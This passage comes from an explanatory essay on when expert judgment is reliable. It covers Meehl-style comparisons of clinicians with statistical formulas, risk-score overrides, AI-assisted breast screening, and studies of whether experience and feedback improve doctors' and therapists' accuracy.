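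Progress in AI has been hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single surprise is compatible with good calibration, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are a sign of poor calibration.

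*What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI, shows a different pattern. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checks the essay's predictions and finds that the technical ones mostly came true, including that chatbots would develop into agents, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Readers remember the essay partly because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how well people usually forecast technology. But it does allow a comparison between technical and political forecasts made by the same person over the same five years.

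### Do experts know their limits?

Klein accepted that confidence can mislead, but thought it misled some experts much less than others. The experts he had studied often refused to judge matters outside their competence. Weather forecasters know that colleagues elsewhere understand the conditions there better, and structural engineers know when a question needs a chemical engineer, or a structural engineer who works with other materials. He suggested that people learn this restraint in jobs with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

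Kahneman had in mind other professionals, such as financial and intelligence analysts, who may know a great deal about one company or conflict and often be right about the next few weeks. Feedback on their long-range judgments is late, sparse and open to interpretation, so they can carry the confidence they earned on short-range questions over to long-range ones, where they have little skill.

The two views are compatible because recognising an unfamiliar situation, as the fire chiefs did at the oil station, is a different skill from judging whether one's own hunch is sound. Kahneman and Klein think that even people who are good at the first are poor at the second. An expert may therefore know to call for help at an unfamiliar fire and still be too confident about one that only looks familiar.

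Klein's claim also rests mostly on his experience of such experts, and he did not measure how often they recognised their limits. Weather forecasters provide stronger support, because researchers have compared their stated confidence with thousands of outcomes. The clinicians who judged babies' monitor readings provide some support too, because they were right more often when they were highly confident. Few engineers or fire commanders have had to put a probability on their judgments, so nobody knows how well calibrated they are.

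## Clinicians compared with statistical formulas

Tetlock's political experts did worse than simple statistical rules. Paul Meehl had reported a similar result for clinicians in 1954, and researchers have since repeated his kind of comparison more than a hundred times. These studies are the main evidence that professionals often combine information badly even when they have the right information.

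### Meehl's design

Meehl distinguished the information about a case from the method used to combine it. In clinical judgment, a person of any profession combines the information in their head, while in mechanical prediction a fixed rule or formula does so. To compare the two methods, a researcher takes cases with known outcomes, gives the clinician and the formula the same information about each, and checks both sets of predictions against the outcomes.

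The information can include interviews and life histories as well as test scores, if someone can code it. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, must have a short list of possible answers. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, according to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025).

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

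Two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's score. Their predictions that a man would break it were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. The psychiatrists could also call a case "uncertain", while the score produced a prediction for every man.

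### How large the advantage is

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while clinicians did clearly better in eight. The 65 include some narrow wins for one side or the other. Even a tie favours the formula, because using one costs less than an expert's time.

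Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result for mental health practitioners in 2006, finding a 13% advantage for formulas. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 comparisons in their analysis favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), did the same for hiring and university admissions, with 25 samples from 17 studies. They compared how closely each method's predictions correlated with later results:

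| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, a formula would pick the better of two workers about 65 times in 100, and an expert about 59 times. The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The table may slightly overstate the formulas' accuracy, because it assumes that employers keep refining the weights as they collect more data. Under a stricter assumption, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any.

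The evidence is weaker for predictions of violence. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine reviews that favoured structured methods, in which assessors work from a fixed list of risk factors. The reviews drew on 46 studies of unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. In many, the researchers never asked a clinician for a prediction. They treated a decision to release someone as a prediction that the person was safe, although officials may release people for other reasons.

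Viljoen and other colleagues compared the two approaches directly in a 2025 meta-analysis. The structured tools still did better, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

### Inconsistency and wrong weights

A clinician can predict less accurately than a formula by treating similar cases differently, giving cues the wrong weights, or ignoring how common an outcome is. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg found a way to separate errors caused by inconsistency from those caused by wrong weights.

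Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Each formula gave the 11 scores the weights that the psychologist seemed to give them, and it used the same weights for every patient.

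Goldberg built 29 formulas, each copying how one psychologist rated patients' scores, and 25 of them were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better than the psychologist. People get tired, bored and distracted, so they rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same scores the same rating.

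But the gain was small. The psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses on average, and the copies reached 0.31. A formula with weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Wrong weights therefore reduced these psychologists' accuracy much more than inconsistency did. Karelaia and Hogarth found the opposite on average, but most of their tasks had only two or three cues, which are easier to weight correctly than 11.

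Goldberg found slight signs that the psychologists noticed real patterns in the scores that the weighted-sum copies of their judgments left out. By his figures, noticing these patterns added about 0.05 to the psychologists' accuracy, while inconsistency reduced it by about 0.07.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying one of them. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and turning it into a formula did not improve it, because averaging had mostly cancelled out individual errors. But this method requires 29 people to read every file.

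### Equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed how little care the weights often need. He and Bernard Corrigan had taken several sets of judgments and compared them with formulas whose weights a computer drew at random. The only restriction was that each cue had to count in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

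| Outcome and judges | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of students, admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

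Formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies, or better, as long as the cues were sensible and each counted in the right direction. The success of the copies is therefore poor evidence that the judges had good weights and merely applied them inconsistently.

Equal weights work because different sets of weights tend to rank cases in a similar order. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as much as the second still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that does the reverse. Like tallying, equal weights also avoid the errors of estimating weights from too few cases. Dawes put the minimum for estimating weights at 15 or 20 cases per cue. The grade predictions had ten cues and only 90 students, so fitted weights had no advantage. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights were clearly better.

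The figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee comes from only 23 students, but the other comparisons don't depend on it.

Dawes still saw a role for experts, because somebody has to know which cues matter and in which direction, and often has to observe them too. The pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease could identify the features that mattered but could not combine them into a useful overall rating. Their severity ratings did not predict how long patients would live, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did.

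### Neglected base rates

These studies can't show how much accuracy clinicians lose by ignoring base rates, because expecting too many psychotic patients overall does not lower the correlation between a clinician's judgments and the actual diagnoses. The mistake matters when someone has to answer yes or no. If 20 of every 100 prisoners would reoffend and a psychiatrist calls 40 of every 100 dangerous, at least 20 of those 40 judgments must be wrong, even if the psychiatrist ranks the prisoners perfectly by risk.

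A formula fitted to past outcomes includes the base rate automatically. Because an equal-weights formula does not, somebody has to decide how high a score must be to predict reoffending, preferably by checking how often people with each score reoffended.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Clinicians can likewise notice rare, decisive facts that nobody thought to include in a formula.

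Meehl accepted this, but replied that researchers can count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the formula means choosing the opposite answer, so it helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician overrides. If the formula is right 70% of the time overall, the clinician has to find a group of cases in which it is right less than half the time. A broken leg easily meets this test, but a feeling that a prisoner is more dangerous than his score suggests may not.

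Staff in Canadian prison and probation services score each offender on a list of risk factors, and may then override the score by moving the person to a higher or lower risk category. This makes it possible to compare their judgment with the score. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) describes a study of 38,689 offenders that measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender ranks above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5. The score reached 0.740, and the overrides 0.456. Several other studies had similar results. One study found that overrides improved the predictions, but it included only 19 overrides.

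The pattern of overrides also suggests that few of them rested on a decisive fact like the broken leg. Staff usually moved people into a higher category. In one sample of sex offenders, they overrode the score in half the cases, almost always upwards. Overrides were also more common when a score fell just inside a category, although there is no reason for decisive facts to cluster there.

The staff may judge better than these figures suggest. An offender in a higher category may get closer supervision, which could prevent the crime that the staff predicted. Frechette and Lussier's study of 15,744 offenders in Quebec also suggests that staff override a score when the predicted risk does not match how they think the service should manage the person. Some overrides may therefore be decisions about supervision rather than predictions.

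People may also reject formulas because a formula's mistakes are easy to see. Goldberg's formula for the psychosis question added three MMPI scores and subtracted two. It was more accurate than any of the 29 psychologists, but Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using it because it made obvious errors. To judge whether the formula was worth keeping, the hospital would have needed to compare those errors with its own staff's errors.

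According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), experts who see a formula's prediction still do worse than the formula alone, apparently because they trust their own judgment too much. An organisation could allow for genuine exceptions that the formula misses ("broken legs") by recording the reason for each override and checking the results, as Wellock proposed for Olympic selectors.

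### Outcomes that are easy to measure

Critics also say that researchers choose outcomes that suit formulas, such as first-year grades. Dawes admitted that most of the outcomes were short-term and not very profound. But in 25 years critics had not produced a deeper outcome that clinicians predicted better. He added that the distant future is harder for everybody to predict, and he saw no reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people do.

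Dawes was right that the critics had no evidence. But when nobody can measure an outcome, neither side can show that it is right, so the critics' failure to find evidence means little.

One university dean objected that a formula's correlation of 0.4 with later success was hardly better than the admissions committee's 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming that somebody could predict what the formula missed. Someone using the formula would choose the better of two applicants about 63 times in 100, compared with about 56 for the committee.

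The objection is stronger where some mistakes do more harm than others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that doctors and diagnostic rules probably differ mostly in how much evidence they require before calling a patient ill. Suppose a doctor catches 95 of 100 ill patients but raises a false alarm for 40 of 100 healthy ones, while a rule catches 85 and raises 20 false alarms. The doctor is the better choice if the disease is deadly and the treatment harmless, but the rule may be better if the treatment is dangerous.

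A good prediction also does not settle what to do. The legal scholar Sonja Starr points out that a judge who knows how likely a prisoner is to reoffend still does not know whether a longer sentence would raise or lower that risk. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly argues that psychologists have compared predictions of illness, but that this is not enough to show that doctors should have to follow treatment guidelines.

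Dawes thought that adding up cues could help even without an outcome to predict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, which opponents said would cause worse injuries, and both sides argued about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each quality, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more likely than the existing one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The method settled the dispute by letting each group judge what it knew about. It did not show that equal weights were correct, since there was no right answer to compare them with.

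### Changing conditions

A formula fitted to old cases may fail when conditions change, while a person might notice and adapt. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence of this in hiring. The main components of managers' jobs, for example, have stayed much the same for decades. A formula can still work after moderate changes, for the same reason that equal weights work. It fails badly only if a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. Even then, they argue, a formula with new weights supplied by an expert would do better than the expert's case-by-case judgment.

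Recht writes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, and that technology companies constantly refit theirs for this reason. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

Hiring and medicine may differ in how fast they change. In both, a fair test compares the formula with a clinician who faces the same change. A clinician who rarely learns how cases turn out may also keep using old weights, and those are harder to inspect or correct than a formula's.

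### Whether the scoring decides the contest

Recht argues that Meehl's scoring method largely determined the result in advance. Clinicians and formulas may use only the recorded information, and their scores are averaged over many cases.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone who has only the records can't tell which 30, so the best forecast for every prisoner is 30%, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, based on a feeling unrelated to whether they will reoffend, gets a worse score of 0.25.

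The same reasoning works for any group with identical records. If q is the share who reoffend and p is the forecast, the group's average Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster, and (p − q)² is zero only if the forecast p equals the group's rate q. Recht shows that under any score averaged over cases, the best answer depends only on the group's rate and the scoring rule. He calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best method.

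The proof is correct, but it applies to an ideal rule that uses the true rates, which real formulas have to estimate. With 11 questionnaire scores, hardly any two patients have identical records, so a researcher can't just count past cases. A clinician who had learned the rates from experience could match the ideal rule. The proof therefore does not explain the empirical finding that even crude formulas that weight every factor equally have beaten experienced professionals, or by how much.

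The restriction to recorded information also cannot explain all the results. Many of the experts in Kuncel and colleagues' hiring studies had extra information and still did worse than the formulas.

Recht also objects to using averages, because people care more about what happens to them than about the average. He is right if the score leaves out something that matters to them, such as an explanation or the seriousness of a particular mistake. But a patient who wants a correct diagnosis, and shows no sign of being an exception, should prefer the method that is right more often for similar patients.

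Recht accepts that formulas do better on the questions Meehl chose. If anything, he overstates their advantage when he says they are never worse, since clinicians clearly did better in eight of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected. His argument is more useful as a warning against extending the result to questions that lack a short list of possible answers, usable records or an agreed way of scoring. He also warns that professionals who constantly defer to formulas may lose their expertise, including the ability to notice when a formula is wrong.

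### Skill in people who lose

A clinician who loses to a formula may still have considerable skill. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers saw financial figures for 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so their judgment would be very useful to a bank with no formula. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for 80%. Only nine of the officers did better, though Dawes chose this ratio after the results were known, which favours it.

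Clinicians also have some skill at predicting violence. Viljoen and colleagues cite a 1994 reanalysis of earlier studies that found clinicians could tell violent from non-violent patients somewhat better than chance.

Losing to a formula also does not show that someone learned in a wicked environment. In a 1961 experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. An exact rule determined each value, and participants learned the right answer after every estimate. This environment was kind and completely predictable, and they learned well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their estimates and the true values. But adding up the three features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97, even though the true rule was more complicated.

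Two studies of criminal risk suggest that feedback helps people match the accuracy of statistical formulas. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked members of the public to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. Participants made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues objected that professionals seldom get such feedback. In their 2020 study, participants who received no feedback did significantly worse than the risk tools.

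Comparisons of clinicians with formulas are consistent with the idea that many clinicians lack the feedback they need to learn how much each cue matters. But these comparisons can't establish it, because they measure how well clinicians judge, not how they learned. To test whether poor feedback is the cause, researchers would have to vary the feedback while keeping the cases and cues the same.

### Structured judgment

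Many assessments now fall between free judgment and a formula. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, describe a continuum from completely unstructured to completely structured methods. In "structured professional judgment", a common method for assessing the risk of violence, the assessor rates each risk factor on a list supported by research, then decides on an overall level of risk without adding up the ratings.

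The list makes assessors consider the same cues in every case, which should reduce inconsistency. They can still take into account a rare but decisive fact that isn't on the list. They also have to explain why the person might become violent, which can help them identify what to do about it.

Structured judgment seems to be about as accurate as a formula. Palo Alto University cites a 2011 review of 68 studies, with almost 26,000 people, in which the two types of tool predicted violence about equally well. Neither was very accurate. A 2012 analysis found that only 41% of the people whom violence tools classed as high-risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low-risk did not. Studies by a tool's own designers also report about twice the accuracy of independent studies, so independent tests are worth looking for when choosing a tool.

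One possible reason that judgment does no harm here, while overrides do, is that an assessor who uses structured judgment rates every case from the same list. Staff who override a score choose which cases to change, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with reoffending. But the studies involved different tools and offenders, so this explanation is only a guess.

*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) recommends that employers use a formula to narrow the field before managers make the final choice. The managers' mistakes then do less harm because every remaining candidate has already scored well. At least four American universities were choosing students this way by the time Dawes wrote.

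### Radiologists working with AI

Meehl's formulas depended on people to turn each case into numbers. AI systems can now read images and medical notes directly, so hospitals increasingly need to know how well professionals work with these systems.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening by radiologists who used AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan without it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

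Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. One sign of this would be fewer cancers appearing between screenings. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial is better evidence about practice than most of Meehl's comparisons because it tested what happened to real patients under each procedure. It showed that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it. But it did not include a group whose scans were read by AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment or made it worse.

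## What years of practice do for doctors and therapists

Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that years of practice should improve judgment where people get good feedback, but help little elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by comparing clinicians with different amounts of experience, following the same clinicians for years, and giving clinicians feedback they had lacked.

### Experience and accuracy in mental health

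Psychologists rarely get clear feedback. No lab test confirms a diagnosis of depression, and a patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made judgments such as diagnoses and forecasts. Clinicians with more training or experience were slightly more accurate, with an effect of d = 0.12, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. According to Mata (2026), in *Evidence-based decision making*, Spengler and Pilipis re-examined the question in 2015 and found an effect of about 0.15. With an effect of 0.15, an experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 54 times in 100.

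Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an almost 13% increase in accuracy, which sounds larger than it is. They probably got this figure by converting d into success rates of 47% and 53%, since 53 is about 13% more than 47.

Most of these studies compared people who already had some training, so they could have missed rapid learning at the start. One 1988 comparison between people with no clinical experience and people with a lot of it found an effect size of 1.71. But Mata notes that the reanalysis found no significant differences when it compared extreme groups such as novices and experts. The studies also defined "experience" in many ways, so any average is hard to interpret.

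### Therapists followed over time

Trainees and veterans differ in more than experience. They trained in different decades, for example, and some weak therapists may have left the profession. Simon Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, avoided this problem by following the same therapists over time. They used records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at an American university's counselling centre, covering about 18 years in all and just under five years for the average therapist. Patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before each session, and the researchers compared each patient's first and last scores.

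Therapy worked about as well as it does in clinical trials, with an average improvement of d = 0.94. But the therapists got slightly worse results as they gained experience. The average improvement shrank by 0.012 a year, equivalent to one fewer success a year among every 148 patients. The decline is unlikely to be due to experienced therapists getting harder patients, because the centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free appointment, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how distressed patients were at the start.

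Results improved over time for 67 of the therapists (39%). Half the therapists had 19 or fewer patients in the data, and with so few, chance alone would produce many upward trends, so the 67 may not all have learned something. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues repeated the analysis at a large German clinic and largely found no relation between experience and outcome (*Does practice really make perfect?*, 2022).

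The American therapists did improve in one respect. Over the years, slightly fewer of their patients left after only one or two sessions. Therapists notice when a patient stops coming, so this is also the outcome on which they got the clearest feedback.

The result fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, because these therapists could see their patients' scores at every session. But nobody required them to use the scores, and a score is hard to learn from. If a student's distress falls by ten points, the cause could be something the therapist said last week or a month ago, or an exam the student passed.

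Simon Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom reported developing professionally over their careers. Therapists also tend to miss patients who are getting worse. In a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues, therapists predicted that three of 550 patients would end therapy worse off than they began. Forty did, and the therapists had identified only one of them.

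### Doctors' years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. They did better on every measure in only one evaluation.

Most of these evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current recommendations. In one survey, doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to know which heart attack treatments saved lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine preventively, which trials had discredited. The older doctors' knowledge was out of date, but they hadn't necessarily become worse at judging individual patients. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had rigorously tested whether experienced doctors were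 better at diagnosis or complex cases.

Doctors could hardly have learned from practice that their belief in lidocaine was wrong. If a drug raises the death rate from 10% to 12%, a doctor who gives it to 50 patients can expect one extra death, far too few to notice. Researchers need thousands of patients to detect such a difference.

The doctors also differed in when they trained. Someone who graduated in 1965 learned medicine before evidence-based guidelines became common, so a gap between old and young doctors in 2000 may reflect their education rather than their years of work. Choudhry and colleagues suggested that the gap might narrow when the younger generation grew older. They also warned that researchers may have left out results that showed no effect of age.

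Experienced doctors may also treat sicker patients. Lee reports in *Impact of Hospitalists Years of Experience on Clinical Outcomes of Inpatients* that patients of hospital doctors with four years' experience were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days, but more likely to die during their stay. These doctors tended to have more severe cases, which could explain the higher death rate.

Researchers can reduce this problem by studying American hospital doctors who work in shifts, since their patients mostly get whichever doctor is on duty. In one study, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and illness. But Harvard Medical School's *Study links physician age patient mortality risk* reports that age made no difference among doctors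 who treated many patients. Regular practice may keep skills from fading, or the older doctors who see few patients may differ in other ways, such as being in poor health.

A later review, *Physicians’ clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021), found results more favourable to experience. It examined 63 evaluations published after the earlier review's search ended. More experienced doctors did better on at least some measures in 43% of them and worse in 22%, while 35% found no relation. The generation gap may have narrowed, as Choudhry and colleagues expected. But Ajmi and Aase also counted a doctor's number of cases as experience and included outcomes such as patients' complaints, so the two reviews did not measure exactly the same thing. Neither review weighted studies by size, so a study of 21 doctors counted as much as one of thousands.

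### Anaesthetists, surgeons and radiologists

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman argued that anaesthetists are better placed than radiologists to develop useful intuitions because they get better feedback. Anaesthetists usually see the effects of their actions quickly, while radiologists learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses or about what they overlook.

This contrast is only an illustration, because Kahneman described the feedback each specialty gets and did not measure its skill. Comparing the specialties' skill fairly would be hard, since no common scale of difficulty covers both keeping a patient's blood pressure steady and finding a tumour in a scan. Even anaesthetists get good feedback on only part of their work. They see a patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, but may never hear that the patient was still confused a week later.

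Surgeons also see many of the consequences of their work soon. Ajmi and Aase found the clearest benefits of experience in safety, particularly in surgery. Six of 11 evaluations of safety favoured more experienced doctors, and none favoured less experienced ones. In a large study of births, complication rates fell by 0.21 percentage points for each year of a doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11 in the second and 0.05 in the third. One would expect this pattern of large early gains and smaller later ones from learning.

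However, one study in the earlier review, of 275 heart bypass surgeons, found that patients were more likely to die if their surgeon had more years in practice, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

The number of operations a surgeon performs predicts patient deaths better than the surgeon's age does. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2003) studied eight types of operation on about 474,000 older Americans. For all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon rarely did the operation. The odds of death for these surgeons' patients were 24% higher for lung surgery and 3.6 times as high for removal of part of the pancreas.

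Practice may not be the only reason surgeons who operate more often get better results, because other doctors send patients to surgeons who already do well. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. Surgeons who had recently done more operations at a hospital had fewer deaths there, but not at their other hospitals. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing a particular team and its routines. Surgery also depends on skilled hands, so better results do not necessarily mean better judgment.

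William Barlow and colleagues (2004) compared 124 American radiologists who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The more experienced ones were less willing to call a scan suspicious, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. Overall, they were no better at telling women with cancer from women without it.

Selective feedback would produce this pattern. When a radiologist calls a healthy woman back, further tests reveal the false alarm. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman goes home, and another clinic may find the disease a year later. The radiologist therefore hears more about false alarms than about missed cancers, like the people in the earlier experiment who saw results only for the companies they picked. But Barlow and colleagues did not measure how much feedback each radiologist received, so this explanation is unproven.

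Doctors who look for growths in the bowel also get little feedback on what they miss. Ajmi and Aase describe a study of more than 100,000 patients in which doctors less than nine years out of specialist training found these growths at a 6% higher rate than doctors who had finished 27 to 51 years earlier. Newer training could explain the difference as well as a lack of feedback could.

### Giving therapists feedback

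To show that feedback causes skill, researchers would have to give feedback to a random half of a group of clinicians, then withdraw it and test whether that half judges better than the rest, but few studies do all of this.

In many trials, therapists received regular reports on their patients' progress, often with a warning when a patient was doing worse than expected. Kim de Jong and colleagues (2021) combined 58 studies covering more than 21,000 patients. Patients whose therapists received the reports improved slightly more than those whose therapists did not (d = 0.15).

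These trials show that the reports help patients, but most leave the reports in place throughout, so they can't show whether therapists would still do better if the reports stopped. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, concluded that feedback on outcomes was related to patients' improvement, but that nobody had shown it to increase therapists' skill.

Feedback may need to come with coaching. Simon Goldberg and a different group of colleagues studied an agency where supervisors regularly reviewed patients' scores and a consultant visited every two weeks. Staff discussed the patients who weren't improving and chose skills to practise. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, results improved slightly over time, and individual therapists improved too, so better hiring could not explain all of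 the gain. But the study covered only one agency and had no comparison group, so something else that changed there could have been responsible.

A 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan followed 45 trainee therapists whose supervisors met them weekly and reviewed recordings of their sessions. The psychologist Daryl Chow reports that clients became less distressed as trainees accumulated hours of practice (d = 0.31), but that trainees did not get better results with later clients than with earlier ones. A trainee's hours also increase as each client's treatment goes on, so some of the apparent benefit of experience could come from clients having had more therapy. If trainees had acquired a general skill, their later clients should have done better, but the average trainee had only four or five clients, which is few for detecting such an effect.

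Evidence that therapists improve through practice outside their sessions is also weak. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that therapists who spent more time working on their skills had better results, while years of experience made no significant difference. But that analysis included only 17 therapists. A 2022 attempt to repeat it failed, according to FORRT's *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, part of an online record of replications.

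### Audit and feedback

In medicine, the usual way to add feedback is "audit and feedback". Someone measures a clinician's performance over some period, often compares it with a guideline or with colleagues' performance, and reports the result. The latest Cochrane review, by Noah Ivers and colleagues (2025), covers 292 studies. On average, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 6.2 percentage points, for example from 60 to about 66 in every 100. The median effect was smaller, at 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss.

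Feedback tended to work better when clinicians had a lot of room to improve and when it covered each person's own work. Comparing clinicians with the best performers and involving a respected colleague also helped.

Most of these studies were randomised trials, so they are good evidence that feedback changes what clinicians do, but not necessarily that it improves their judgment. A doctor who learns that he prescribes twice as many antibiotics as his colleagues can prescribe half as many without getting better at telling which patients need them.

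Organisations also collect feedback that staff never use. For *Staff feedback within an acute mental health hospital*, Deveau and Bradshaw (2025) interviewed 11 people at a hospital in Wales. One said that managers put patients' scores from a quarterly survey into a spreadsheet and presented them, but that "nothing gets done" with the written comments. Staff could learn only that something was wrong from an average score, but they might have learned what to change from the comments.

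### Practice on cases with known answers

Radiologists can get the feedback their work lacks by practising on old scans. Follow-up has already shown which patients had cancer, so radiologists can learn immediately what they missed. British breast screening has a long-running scheme of this kind, called PERFORMS.

Berta Geller and colleagues (2014) tested training with such cases in a randomised trial completed by 102 American doctors who read mammograms. One group worked through cases with explanations on a DVD at their own pace, another attended a seminar led by experts, and a third had no training. On a later test, doctors in the DVD group were more likely than untrained doctors to be right when they called a scan suspicious, and they did not raise more false alarms. The seminar group raised more false alarms than the untrained group.

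This trial comes closest to testing whether feedback causes skill, but the DVD included teaching as well as answers. Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly in an experiment with pigeons. They showed the birds microscope images of breast tissue and gave them food for correctly choosing "benign" or "malignant". The pigeons went from guessing to about 85% correct in roughly two weeks, and did nearly as well on images they had never seen. Pigeons can't understand verbal explanations, so they must have learned from the images and the feedback.

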